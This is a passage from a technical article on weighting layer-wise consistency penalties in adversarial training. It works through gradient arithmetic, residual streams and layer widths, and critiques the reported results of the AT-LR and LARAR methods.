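These totals are upper bounds, because contributions that point in different directions partly cancel. If all ten were at right angles to one another, the first layer would receive 1.7, 3.2 or 9.2 units instead of 4.5, 10 or 26. If g = 1 and half of the contributions pointed directly against the other half, it would receive nothing.

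The value of g also determines which penalties contribute most to the first layer's gradient. At g = 0.8, the layer's own penalty supplies 22% of the total and the penalty on layer 10 supplies 3%. At g = 1.2, the layer's own penalty supplies 4%, and the penalties on the last three layers together supply half. Adding layers makes little difference at g = 0.8, where the total stays below 5 at any depth, but at g = 1.2 the total would reach 187 in a twenty-layer network.

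The forward limit σ_max also applies to g, because the backward step multiplies by the same matrix transposed, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. But a gradient and a forward perturbation can grow at different rates. In the layer that doubles one unit and halves the rest, a gradient on the second unit halves at every step back, even though the layer can double a perturbation.

### The balance with the task loss

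A smaller λ or an optimiser like Adam can compensate for a larger gradient. The balance between the penalties and the task loss is harder to correct because it differs from layer to layer.

Suppose the task loss also arrives at layer 10 with a gradient of length 1. This gradient reaches layer 1 with length g⁹, which is 0.13, 1 or 5.2 for the three values of g. With λ = 1, the penalties can outweigh the task loss in layer 1 by a factor of 33 at g = 0.8, 10 at g = 1, and 5 at g = 1.2. The imbalance is worst when gradients shrink, because the task gradient passes back through nine layers, while gradients from the early penalties pass through only a few. Reducing λ to 0.1 would still leave a factor of 3.3 in layer 1 at g = 0.8, while in layer 10 the penalty gradient would be only a tenth as large as the task gradient. Little prevents a layer trained mainly by consistency penalties from drifting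 towards a constant output, which would make those penalties zero.

Layer weights can equalize the totals. For every layer to receive 1 unit, the last layer needs a weight of 1 and every earlier layer a weight of 1 − g. At g = 0.8, each of the first nine layers has a weight of 0.2. At g = 1, their weights are zero, so only the last layer is penalized. At g = 1.2, their weights would have to be negative, because the last layer's penalty alone gives layer 1 more than 5 units.

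The example also assumes that every penalty's gradient starts at the same length, and whether that holds depends on the distance used. The gradient of squared distance is proportional to the shift in the activation. If the shift grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer going forward and the gradient grows by 1.2 per layer going back, each penalty's gradient is 1.44 times as long at layer 1 as the previous penalty's. The total is then up to 85 units in layer 1, compared with 5.2 in layer 10. Unsquared relative error avoids this because its gradient on the perturbed activation has length 1/‖h‖ regardless of the size of the shift.

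### Residual networks

ResNets and transformers add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it:

h_l = h_{l−1} + F_l(h_{l−1})

The direct path from h_{l−1} to h_l is called a skip connection. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain its effect with three linear layers in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Without skip connections, the output is W₃W₂W₁x, so both activations and gradients depend on a product of three matrices. With them, the output expands into eight terms, the first of which is x. If each matrix multiplies its input by 0.1, backpropagation through the three layers scales a gradient by 0.001 without skip connections and by 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 with them.

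This makes g = 1 the most realistic column for a residual network. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) supports this, having measured that the length of the gradient usually changed little across an attention block in transformers. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), however, reports disproportionately large gradients in the early layers of pre-norm transformers, which normalise the input to each block but not the residual stream itself. The two findings are compatible, because growth of 5% per layer is barely noticeable at any one layer but multiplies a gradient by 4.8 over 32 layers.

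Skip connections also carry the perturbation forward. Suppose an attack shifts the activation at layer 1 by a vector c of length 1, and the later layers add the same outputs as before. The difference h' − h is then c at all ten layers, and the squared-distance penalties sum to 10. If the same shift first appeared at layer 10, the logits would change identically, but the penalty would be 1. When the shift starts at layer 1, the ten gradients all point along c, so the first layer receives the full 10 units allowed by the upper bound.

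Real networks do not always pass a shift along unchanged. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the network wrote vectors that pointed partly against the stream, which the paper interprets as erasing information. Around the middle this changed abruptly, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. These results are averages over the whole stream, so they don't show what happens to an attacker's shift. Still, they make it plausible that the layers after an early shift sometimes remove it without a penalty, which would make an early penalty stricter than necessary.

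One way to avoid repeated counting is to compare each layer's own contribution, F_l, on the clean and perturbed inputs. The shift c would then add 1 to the penalty at layer 1 and nothing at later layers. But a later layer that removed c would have to output a different vector on the perturbed input than on the clean one, so the penalty would discourage the correction.

### Longer activations in deeper layers

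*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1 to a running vector, the squared lengths add up to L on average, so the running vector has a length of about √L. For ten layers, that is about 3.2. If the added vectors all pointed the same way, the length would be 10.

Two papers report how much the residual stream grows in trained language models. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured this growth over the range of layers they analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports it across five sampled layers in each model, excluding the final layers, at the last token of arithmetic problems.

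| Model | Growth in length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | Dhor and Chen |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | Dhor and Chen |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | Dhor and Chen |
| GPT-J 6B | 3.1 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.7 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

The growth can be even steeper. Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, found that the median length in one model of 7 to 8 billion parameters rose 13-fold, from 40.8 at layer 7 to 547.3 at layer 28.

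In a pre-norm transformer, little prevents this growth. Each block normalises its input, so a larger residual stream norm barely changes what the block computes. However, the gradient that passes back through the normalisation shrinks as the norm grows. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes this asymmetry between the forward and backward passes.

The gradient of cosine distance is also inversely proportional to the activation's length. For the same angle between clean and perturbed activations, a cosine penalty on the last sampled layer of Llama 3.1 8B would start with a gradient 8.8 times smaller than one on the first. Suppose the ten-layer example has g = 1 and activation length grows steadily by a factor of 8.8 from the first layer to the last. The total gradient at layer 1 falls from 10 units to 4.2, and at layer 10 it falls from 1 to 0.11. The first layer then receives 37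 times as much gradient as the last, up from ten times. Making each layer's weight proportional to the average length of its clean activations would restore the ratio to ten.

Squared distance has the opposite bias. If the relative error is the same at every layer, the penalty's gradient grows in proportion to the activation's length, and the penalties on the deepest layers are the strongest.

In a pre-norm transformer, the length of the residual stream determines how much the next block can turn it, even though each block normalises its input. If a block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream, a stream of length 10 turns by 27 degrees and one of length 100 turns by 3 degrees. An attack that lengthens the stream can therefore weaken the effect of every later layer without changing the cosine distance at the layer where it acts.

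Some architectures control the length directly. Figliolia and Millidge keep the stream's direction on a sphere of fixed radius and track its length separately. In their experiments, standard networks reached lengths up to 120 times greater. The older post-norm design normalises the stream after every block, but *SiameseNorm* (2026) notes that this can make gradients vanish or explode as depth increases.

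### Confining each penalty to its own layer

A designer can prevent accumulation altogether by detaching each layer's input. To detach a vector is to apply a stop-gradient to it. If f_l is the function that layer l computes, training evaluates the penalty on

f_l( sg(h_{l−1}) )

instead of on h_l. The value is the same, but the gradient reaches only the weights of layer l. The task loss still uses the ordinary h_l and trains the whole network. Every layer in the ten-layer example then receives exactly 1 unit from the penalties, whatever the value of g. The price is a second evaluation of each penalised layer.

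This differs from the stop-gradient in AR-AT, which holds the clean activation fixed but lets the gradient on the perturbed one flow back through all the earlier layers.

Detaching prevents coordination between layers. For example, suppose a network has a reliable input r and an input s that an attacker can raise by 1. The first layer computes h₁ = r + a·s and the second computes h₂ = b·h₁. The attack shifts h₁ by a and h₂ by ab, so the squared-distance penalties are a² and a²b². The best solution is a = 0, which removes the attacker's influence and keeps r.

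Suppose training starts at a = 1 and b = 3. With ordinary penalties, the derivative with respect to a is 2 from the first penalty and 18 from the second, which is larger because layer 2 triples the shift. With detached inputs, a receives only the 2. The second penalty can change only b, with a derivative of 6, and lowering b weakens r as much as s. Detaching therefore gives the first layer no gradient information about which shifts the later layers will amplify, and those later layers are left to shrink a perturbation that has already mixed with the useful signal.

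A compromise is to detach only between blocks of layers. With blocks of two, no layer receives more than 1 + g units, and the two layers in each block can still adjust to each other.

### Late layers or all layers

The main argument for penalising every layer is that it can stop a perturbation before it grows. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) suggests which layers have a perturbation to stop. It compares clean and perturbed activations at each layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities among a set of images in one set of activations matches the pattern in another, and a score of 1 means that the patterns match.

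In ordinary networks, the score stayed high through the early layers, up to a third of the network on two of the three datasets, and fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks it stayed high almost throughout and dropped only in the last ten layers or so. (Their count treats each convolution, normalisation and activation as a separate layer, which gives the CIFAR-10 network about 80.)

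So adversarial training alone makes most of the network consistent as measured by CKA, and an additional penalty has the most left to correct near the output. But the evidence for ignoring early layers is weaker than it looks, because CKA doesn't detect a rotation of the activations that is the same for all images. In the ordinary networks, an early difference too small to lower the CKA score still changed the output completely.

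Cianfarani and colleagues also found that the later layers overfit. Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 98.2% of perturbed training images correctly but only 44.2% of perturbed test images. The early layers settled within about ten epochs, whereas the later ones kept changing after the loss on perturbed validation images had begun to rise. They concluded that robust training needs layer-specific regularisation, and their results suggest applying it to the deeper layers.

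More recent work adds that the standard attack may train those deep layers badly. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Training via Gradient-diversified Backpropagation*, found that attacks computed from the output loss mainly disturb deep layers, and that networks trained on them remain vulnerable to LAFEAT, an attack that uses hidden activations. Their remedy changes how training makes x'. They add to the attack's objective a distance between clean and perturbed activations at a randomly chosen hidden layer, with a random weight between −1 and 1. The training loss itself gains no penalty. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report:

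| Training method | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with hidden-layer term | LAFEAT | LAFEAT with hidden-layer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38.07% | 38.71% | 38.68% | 43.67% |
| TRADES | 45.34% | 45.86% | 40.08% | 43.91% |
| MART | 41.76% | 42.05% | 41.12% | 44.46% |

MART is related to TRADES but puts more emphasis on misclassified images. The gains under LAFEAT are 3 to 5 points, but an attacker would choose whichever attack works better. Measured by the lower of the two accuracies in each case, the improvement is 0.6 points for adversarial training, 3.8 for TRADES and 0.9 for MART. The baselines are also weak, probably because He and colleagues trained without data augmentation.

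Although the added term could apply to any hidden layer, it helped mostly at the end of the network. He and colleagues measured how well each block's activations grouped perturbed images by class. For adversarial training under PGD, adding the term raised this score from 28.4% to 29.3% in the first block and from 22.3% to 37.8% in the last. Layer ablations by Liu and colleagues and by Waseda and colleagues also favoured late layers.

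The gradient arithmetic is another reason to penalise late layers, at least in residual networks. When g is close to 1, the gradient from a penalty on the last hidden layer reaches every earlier layer at nearly full strength, so early penalties mostly add pressure where clean and perturbed activations differ least. Early penalties are easier to justify in a plain network whose gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers. At g = 0.8, a penalty on layer 10 contributes only 0.13 units of gradient at layer 1, and adding one on layer 5 would contribute another 0.41.

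## Weighting layers of different widths: a three-layer example

The ten-layer example assumed that the gradient of every layer's penalty starts at the same length. This is rarely true when layers differ in width, and the common corrections for width equalise the penalties' values but not the lengths of their gradients.

An example classifier has 3,072 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024, 256 and 16 units. The root-mean-square activation in every layer is 1. An attack typically shifts each unit by 0.1, in a direction unrelated to the clean activation, so the shift vector is at right angles to the clean activation vector. In a layer of d units, the clean activation vector has length √d, which gives 32, 16 and 4 for the three layers. The shifts have lengths of 3.2, 1.6 and 0.4.

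### Equal values, unequal gradients

The summed squared distance is the squared length of the shift, or 0.01 × d. It is 10.24 in the widest layer, 2.56 in the middle one and 0.16 in the narrowest. The 16-unit layer therefore contributes about 1% of the total penalty, even though the attack disturbs each of its units as much as those in the other layers.

Mean squared distance divides each sum by d, so it is 0.01 in every layer. Relative error is 0.1 and cosine distance is about 0.005 in every layer, because the norms of the shift and the clean activation both grow with √d.

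The gradients scale differently with width. With the clean activation h held fixed, the gradient of the summed squared distance with respect to h' is 2(h' − h), which has length 0.2√d. The mean squared distance divides this gradient by d, so its length is 0.2/√d. By the formulas given earlier, the gradient has length 1/√d for relative error and about 0.1/√d for cosine distance.

| Penalty | Value at widths 1,024 / 256 / 16 | Gradient length at widths 1,024 / 256 / 16 |
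|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 10.24 / 2.56 / 0.16 | 6.4 / 3.2 / 0.8 |
| Mean of squares | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.006 / 0.0125 / 0.05 |
| Relative error | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.25 |
| Cosine distance | 0.005 / 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.003 / 0.006 / 0.025 |
| Sum divided by √d | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 |

The widest layer's gradient is eight times as long as the narrowest layer's when the penalty uses sums, but only an eighth as long when it uses the mean, relative error or cosine distance. These last three measures don't depend on width. Moving an activation by a distance of 0.4 removes the entire shift in the 16-unit layer but only an eighth of it in the 1,024-unit layer, so the same movement lowers them much faster in the narrow layer.

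Dividing the sum by √d gives all three gradients a length of 0.2 but leaves the values unequal. Dividing by d^p gives a value of 0.01 · d^(1−p) and a gradient of length 0.2 · d^(½−p). The values are equal only at p = 1 and the gradient lengths only at p = ½, so no power of d equalises both.

A designer who wants all layers to approach consistency at the same rate might prefer the plain sum. If gradient descent acted directly on the activations with a learning rate of 0.05, the sum would remove 10% of the shift in every layer at each step, while the mean would remove 0.6% in the narrowest layer and 0.01% in the widest. However, training can change activations only by changing the weights that produce them.

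### Gradients at the weight matrices

For a dense layer, *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the gradient of the weight matrix as g aᵀ, where a is the incoming activation and g is the gradient at the layer's weighted sums. Entry (i, j) of this matrix is g_i · a_j, so the squared entries sum to ‖g‖² · ‖a‖² and the gradient's length is ‖g‖ · ‖a‖. A larger incoming activation therefore produces a larger weight gradient, even if the penalty at the layer's output is unchanged.

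With the √d rule, ‖g‖ is 0.2 in every layer (ignoring ReLU). If the 3,072 inputs also have a typical size of 1, the incoming vectors have lengths of 55.4, 32 and 16. The weight gradients are then 11.1, 6.4 and 3.2, so they differ between layers even though the gradients at the activations are equal.

| Divisor of the summed squared distance | 3,072 to 1,024 | 1,024 to 256 | 256 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
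| 1 (sum) | 355 | 102 | 12.8 |
| √d | 11.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| d (mean) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| √(d_in · d) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this network, the mean comes closer to equal weight gradients than the √d rule does, because the narrower layers, which the mean weights more heavily, also have narrower inputs. Exact equality requires dividing the sum by √(d_in · d), where d_in is the width of the incoming layer. If layers became wider with depth, this divisor would still work, but the mean would weight the early layers more heavily.

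These figures cover one image and leave out the gradients that reach each layer from later penalties.

### Noise in the narrow layer

A narrow layer also gives a less reliable measurement. If the shifts are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, each squared shift divided by 0.01 follows a chi-squared distribution with mean 1 and variance 2. Averaging over d units divides the variance by d, so the mean squared shift has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d) across inputs. This is 35% for 16 units, 9% for 256 and 4% for 1,024.

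Dividing by width therefore gives the largest activation gradient to the layer with the noisiest penalty. If all three layers were noisy measurements of one common shift per unit, the most precise combined estimate would weight each layer's mean in inverse proportion to its variance. The variance is proportional to 1/d, so the weights would be proportional to d, as they are in the plain sum.

In practice, noise is a minor reason to prefer the sum. The layers have different functions, and there is no need for a single estimate of their average shift. Training also averages over a batch, which reduces the variation in the narrow layer from 35% to 3% with 128 independent images. Noise matters more when batches are very small or when a designer sets weights from a handful of inputs.

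Width is only a rough guide to noise, because real shifts are not independent across units. If the shifts in the 1,024-unit layer all lay along 16 equally strong directions, their mean square would also vary by 35%.

Uncertainty weighting would not correct for this. *MAdam* (2026) describes it as learning a noise level σ for each loss term and giving the term a weight of 1/(2σ²). In the usual form, training minimises L/(2σ²) + ln σ, and setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = L. The weight therefore depends on the average size of the loss, not on how much the loss varies between images. Three layers with a mean squared shift of 0.01 would receive the same weight even if the shift varied more between images in one layer than in another.

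### Bottlenecks and bypasses

The case for giving a narrow layer more weight is strongest when the layer is a bottleneck that all information must pass through. In the example, a perturbation that leaves the 16-unit layer unchanged can't change the answer. The same is true of the wider layers, but much of what changes there has no effect on later layers. The matrix from 1,024 to 256 units responds to at most 256 independent directions, so at least 768 have no effect on the next layer. On average, at most a quarter of a random shift's squared length lies in the directions that affect the next layer. For the matrix from 256 to 16 units, the share is at most a sixteenth.

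The example's numbers fit this picture exactly if each matrix preserves the length of the effective part of the shift. The squared shift then falls from 10.24 in the first layer to 2.56 in the second and 0.16 in the third, so over 98% of the summed penalty on the first layer comes from changes that never reach the third. An attack, however, searches for shifts that reach the output instead of choosing a random direction, and a penalty on the wide layer is less wasteful against those shifts.

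A narrow layer should get less weight if information can bypass it. Some residual blocks squeeze the activation into a few channels and then expand it again, while a skip connection carries the original activation around the block. Making the narrow layer perfectly consistent would not reduce the shift in the activation on the skip connection.

Even in a true bottleneck, a heavy penalty can reduce accuracy. A wide layer can absorb a perturbation in directions that the next layer doesn't use, but a 16-unit layer feeding ten logits has few unused directions. Suppressing a shift there is more likely to also suppress differences that separate the classes, so it makes sense to raise a bottleneck's penalty weight gradually while monitoring clean accuracy.

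For convolutional networks, the designer first has to decide whether width means the number of output values or the number of channels. On a CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-18's first block outputs 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions, or 65,536 values, and its last block outputs 8,192, so a sum over all values gives more weight to the first block. If the penalty first averages each channel over its positions, as AR-AT does, the widths are 64 and 512, and the sum gives more weight to the last block. AR-AT's default version avoids this imbalance because all the layers it penalises in ResNet-18 have 512 channels.

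### Practice in perceptual losses and feature distillation

The width problem came up early in training image generators with perceptual losses, which compare two images through the activations they produce in a fixed, pretrained classifier. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei, 2016) divides the squared distance at a layer by the product of its channels, height and width, which is the mean rule. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* justifies this divisor on the grounds that it keeps the scale consistent across layers. In the three-layer example, it does so for the values but not for the gradients.

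Even the layers' penalty values are equal only if a typical unit changes by the same amount in every layer. In *Photographic Image Synthesis with Cascaded Refinement Networks*, Chen and Koltun (2017) initially weighted each layer's sum of absolute differences by the inverse of the number of elements in the layer. After 100 epochs, they rescaled the weights to make each layer's expected contribution the same, which also accounts for how much the activations in each layer differ.

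The right divisor also depends on the distance measure. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compares Gram matrices, which hold the dot product of every pair of channels across positions. For N channels with M positions each and standard Gaussian activations, the paper derives an expected summed squared difference of 4MN² and divides each layer's loss by it. The constant should be about 2, because the product of two independent standard Gaussian values has a variance of 1, not 2 as in the derivation, but this error doesn't affect the balance between layers. By this rule, the first and last blocks of ResNet-18 need the same divisor, since 1,024 × 64² = 16 × 512². The mean rule would give them divisors that differ by a factor of eight.

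Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, a perceptual distance, in adversarial training. LPIPS scales the activation at each position to length 1 across channels, then divides by the square root of the number of positions. Each layer's squared contribution is therefore twice the average cosine distance over positions, whatever the number of channels. But the gradient of this contribution still shrinks with the square root of the total number of units if the typical size of their activations is the same.

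Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS as a limit on the attack, not as a penalty in the training loss. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their network kept 32.5% accuracy when an attacker could choose among five kinds of attack for each image. Networks given ordinary adversarial training kept 0.5% or 12.3%, depending on how the training measured perturbation size. This is good evidence for training against attacks limited by perceptual distance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the layer normalisation.

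Activation size also causes a problem in feature distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher's hidden activations. *Normalized Feature Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that a student trained on the original features mainly learned to match their magnitude and did not become very similar to the teacher. The paper therefore normalises the features before matching them. *CanKD* (2025) also normalises both networks' feature maps before taking the squared distance.

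In *data2vec*, a self-supervised method, Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022) averaged the activations of several teacher layers into one target. They normalised each layer first, partly so that layers with large norms would not dominate. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) predicted several layers separately. They standardised each target vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a vector of d entries a squared norm of d. All their target layers had the same width, so this put them on the same scale. With layers of different widths, a summed loss would still give the wider ones more weight.

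The data2vec loss in Vector Institute's *mmlearn.modules.losses.data2vec* also follows the √d rule if the user sums it over units, because its default scale is 1/√d. If the user averages it instead, the total divisor becomes d^1.5, and the narrowest layer's activation gradient in the example would be 64 times as long as the widest layer's. Anyone copying a loss from a library therefore needs to check both the scale and whether the code sums or averages.

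Unequal layer losses can have serious effects. *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (2022) trained a model to reconstruct the weights of other neural networks. When the size of the weights differed between layers, the reconstructed networks worked only if the loss was normalised layer by layer. The imbalance came from the size of the values rather than the number of units, but it also meant that a low total loss could hide a badly reconstructed layer.

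Unlike perceptual losses and distillation with a fixed teacher, consistency training changes the network that measures the distance. If the penalty divides by the length of the clean activation, training can lower the penalty by making that activation longer, so the normalising factor needs a stop-gradient.

### Setting the weights

A practical procedure first normalises each layer's squared distance by dividing it by the average squared length of that layer's clean activations over the batch, with a stop-gradient on the average. This removes the effect of differences in width and typical activation size, and gives 0.01 for every layer in the example.

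The next step is to compute each layer's penalty separately, with a weight of 1, on several batches of perturbed inputs from the training attack, and record the length of its gradient. It is natural to take this gradient with respect to the layer's own weight matrix, since training changes those weights. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed how to compute the length efficiently for every example. For a dense layer, the length is the product of the lengths of two vectors, so the first layer of the example needs 4,096 numbers per image instead of a matrix with 3.1 million entries. The shortcut is less useful when a layer applies the same weights at many positions, because its memory use then grows with the square of the sequence length, and computing the full gradient can be more efficient (*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict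 Gradient Noise Scale*, 2024).

Then set each layer's weight to

w_l = s_l / G_l

where G_l is the measured gradient length and s_l is the share the layer should have. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022) uses the same idea to balance several losses at a model's output. It divides each gradient by a running average of its length, so that a weight directly states that loss's share of the total. In the three-layer example, equal shares at the weight matrices require weights in the ratio 2.3 : 2 : 1, from the widest layer to the narrowest. At the activations, the ratio would be 8 : 4 : 1. To give a bottleneck twice the share of the other layers, double its s_l.

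The task loss's gradient is also worth recording in the same places, because the combined penalties can still outweigh it in early layers. *GradNorm* (2017), a method for balancing several tasks, usually measures gradients at the last layer of weights that all tasks share. In the example, only the first weight matrix receives gradients from all three penalties and the task loss, so it is the place to compare the penalties' combined effect with the task loss's and to choose λ.

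The weights shouldn't follow the gradients too closely. If training cuts the narrow layer's shift from 0.1 to 0.01 per unit, the gradient of its squared penalty shrinks tenfold. Equalising the gradients again would multiply that layer's weight by ten, although it now needs the least correction. *Non-Intrusive Hyperreduction by a Physics-Augmented Neural Network with Second-Order Sobolev Training* (2026) warns that amplifying small losses like this can make parameter updates too large. It instead scales down a dominant loss, giving each of n losses the weight (1 − its share of the total)/(n − 1). For the example's summed penalties, the weights are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.49, and the narrow layer's contribution rises only from 1.2% to 3.6%. The formula prevents one layer from dominating, but a very small penalty still contributes little.

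The simplest safeguard is to measure once after a few epochs and then fix the weights, much as Chen and Koltun did. If the balance changes a lot during training, the weights can instead be updated as in *Neptuna* (2026), whose code by default records losses or gradients at every step but changes the weights only once per epoch. *D2ML* (2026) limits its normalising factor to between 0.1 and 10.

Training the layer weights along with the network is riskier because, with a plain weighted sum, training could lower the loss by moving all the weight to the layer with the smallest penalty. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) uses learned layer weights in a similarity penalty with a different formula. The deepest candidate layer ended with a weight of zero for every combination of datasets reported.

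## Weights set by measured vulnerability: AT-LR and LARAR

The length of a penalty's gradient shows how hard the penalty pulls on the network, but not how much an attack disturbs each layer. Two methods measure that disturbance and use it to decide where to penalise. AT-LR, from 2022, penalises only the layers that an attack disturbs most. LARAR, from 2026, penalises every hidden layer and tries to learn the layer weights during training. Both measure the disturbance at layer l as a relative error:

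R_l = ‖h_l(x') − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖

If the clean activation has length 10 and the attack shifts it by a vector of length 2, R_l is 0.2.

### Relative error as a vulnerability score

A high score means that a layer's activation changed a lot, but the change may have come from an earlier layer. Suppose the scores of four successive layers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Layer 2 tripled the relative change and layer 3 passed it on, yet both score 0.3. Dividing each score by the one before it would distinguish them, giving 3 for layer 2 and 1 for layer 3. Neither AT-LR nor LARAR does this, so both can penalize a layer that only passed on a change from an earlier one.

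Because the score divides by the length of the clean activation, training can lower it by lengthening that activation unless the denominator has a stop-gradient. Neither method's published loss includes one.

### How AT-LR selects layers

Khalooei and colleagues start by training an ordinary network and attacking it with PGD. They compute the relative error at every layer for a small sample of images, then take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all these values together. The method flags layer l if

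R_l − μ > η · σ

where η is a threshold that the user tunes for each network. Suppose five layers have average relative errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.13. Ignoring variation between images, the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.11. Layer 3 is 1.98 standard deviations above the mean, so η = 1 flags that layer alone and η = 2 flags nothing.

The threshold η needs tuning partly because, among L layers, no layer's average can be more than √(L − 1) standard deviations above the overall mean. In a network with four layers the limit is 1.73, so η = 2 could never flag a layer, however badly the attack disturbed it. The rule also compares layers only with each other, so if an attack changed every layer by 90%, none would be flagged.

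AT-LR then trains a new network on perturbed inputs with the loss

total loss = CE(x') + Σ γ_l R_l, summed over the flagged layers only

The user chooses each constant γ_l, so the measurement determines which layers to penalise but not how strongly. The list of layers also comes from an ordinary network and stays fixed during robust training, even though that training may change which layers are most vulnerable.

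### Results for AT-LR

The most informative experiment uses a toy problem, in which a small network separates points on two interleaving half-circles. Khalooei and colleagues penalised each of its three hidden layers in turn. They report a score that adds up the accuracies at six FGSM budgets from 0 to 0.5. Dividing their scores by six gives these average accuracies:

| Training attack or method | No penalty | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (flagged) |
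|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.0% | 79.4% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| FGSM with a random start | 79.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| PGD | 76.7% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| TRADES | 79.6% | 77.0% | 77.3% | 84.3% |

Penalising the flagged layer helped with all four training methods, and penalising another layer lowered the average in seven of eight cases. This is the best evidence in the paper for choosing layers by measurement. However, the flagged layer is also the last hidden layer, and late layers worked best in several image experiments that didn't measure vulnerability. The toy problem therefore can't show whether the penalty helped because the layer was vulnerable or because it was late in the network.

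On CIFAR-10, Khalooei and colleagues trained with the version of PGD from AutoAttack that sets its own step sizes. They report these accuracies under FGSM:

| Network | Penalty | Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | None | 83.68% | 74.69% | 72.21% | 50.04% | 41.45% |
| VGG-19 | AT-LR | 83.55% | 75.32% | 73.35% | 52.36% | 46.01% |
| WideResNet | None | 82.60% | 50.12% | 47.11% | 41.46% | 40.01% |
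| WideResNet | AT-LR | 81.81% | 53.21% | 48.17% | 43.01% | 42.65% |

VGG-19 is a plain convolutional network with 19 layers of weights. At a perturbation of 0.03, about the usual 8/255, the penalty raised its accuracy by 1.14 points. The paper's headline improvements of 8.52% and 7.55% for the two networks are sums over the five columns, so the average gains are 1.7 and 1.5 points. Without the penalty, the two networks' accuracies differ by 25 points at 0.03, although their clean accuracies are almost equal. Khalooei and colleagues don't explain that gap. They also don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, which readers would need to know to judge a gain of one or two points.

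In both CIFAR-10 networks, the penalty applies only to the second layer, so its gradient reaches just the first two of VGG-19's 19 layers. The other 17 train on the classification loss alone. The choice of layer is uncertain, because the paper identifies the first layer as VGG-19's most vulnerable in one passage and the second in another. No table compares the second layer with a late one.

### What one-step tests leave unproved

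Every accuracy in these tables was measured under the one-step FGSM attack, so the results don't show that the penalty helps against attacks that recompute the gradient at each step. Caution seems warranted because PGD, an attack of that kind, produced much larger relative errors than FGSM in all the paper's experiments.

A network's accuracy can differ greatly between the attacks. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 85.3% accuracy under FGSM and 10.4% under PGD. AT-LR's CIFAR-10 networks were trained on iterated attacks, so such a large drop is less likely. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), accuracy under FGSM tracked accuracy under AutoAttack, but only for networks without gradient masking. Relying on FGSM accuracy would therefore require ruling out masking first, which FGSM alone can't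 do.

FGSM accuracy can greatly overstate robustness, as one of AT-LR's largest reported gains shows. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 33.73% to 55.52% at a budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, an attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, so no network could classify more than about a tenth of them correctly. Both figures must then be far above the true robust accuracy, and the gain of 21.79 points shows only that FGSM failed more often against the network trained with the penalty.

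### LARAR

LARAR applies the same score to network intrusion detection, in which a classifier labels records of network traffic as normal or malicious. Nasir and colleagues used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of simulated traffic. Their network takes 42 features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The training loss is

CE + 0.2 · A + 1.0 · G + 0.5 · F + 0.3 · (w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2)

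CE is the average of the classification losses on clean and perturbed inputs. A is the loss of two auxiliary classifiers, one on each hidden layer, both trained on clean inputs. G is the squared distance between the input gradients on x and x', and F is the squared distance between the activations in the last hidden layer. R_1 and R_2 are relative errors averaged over a batch, which accounts for the difference in width between the layers' values. The layer weights w_1 and w_2 start at 1, and the optimiser updates them together with the network.

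The main comparison is with ADV_NN, an earlier detector from Heydari and Nyarko (2025) that already has the 128 and 64 units, the gradient term G and the smoothing term F. Nasir and colleagues trained their own version of it and report these accuracies at a budget of 0.3:

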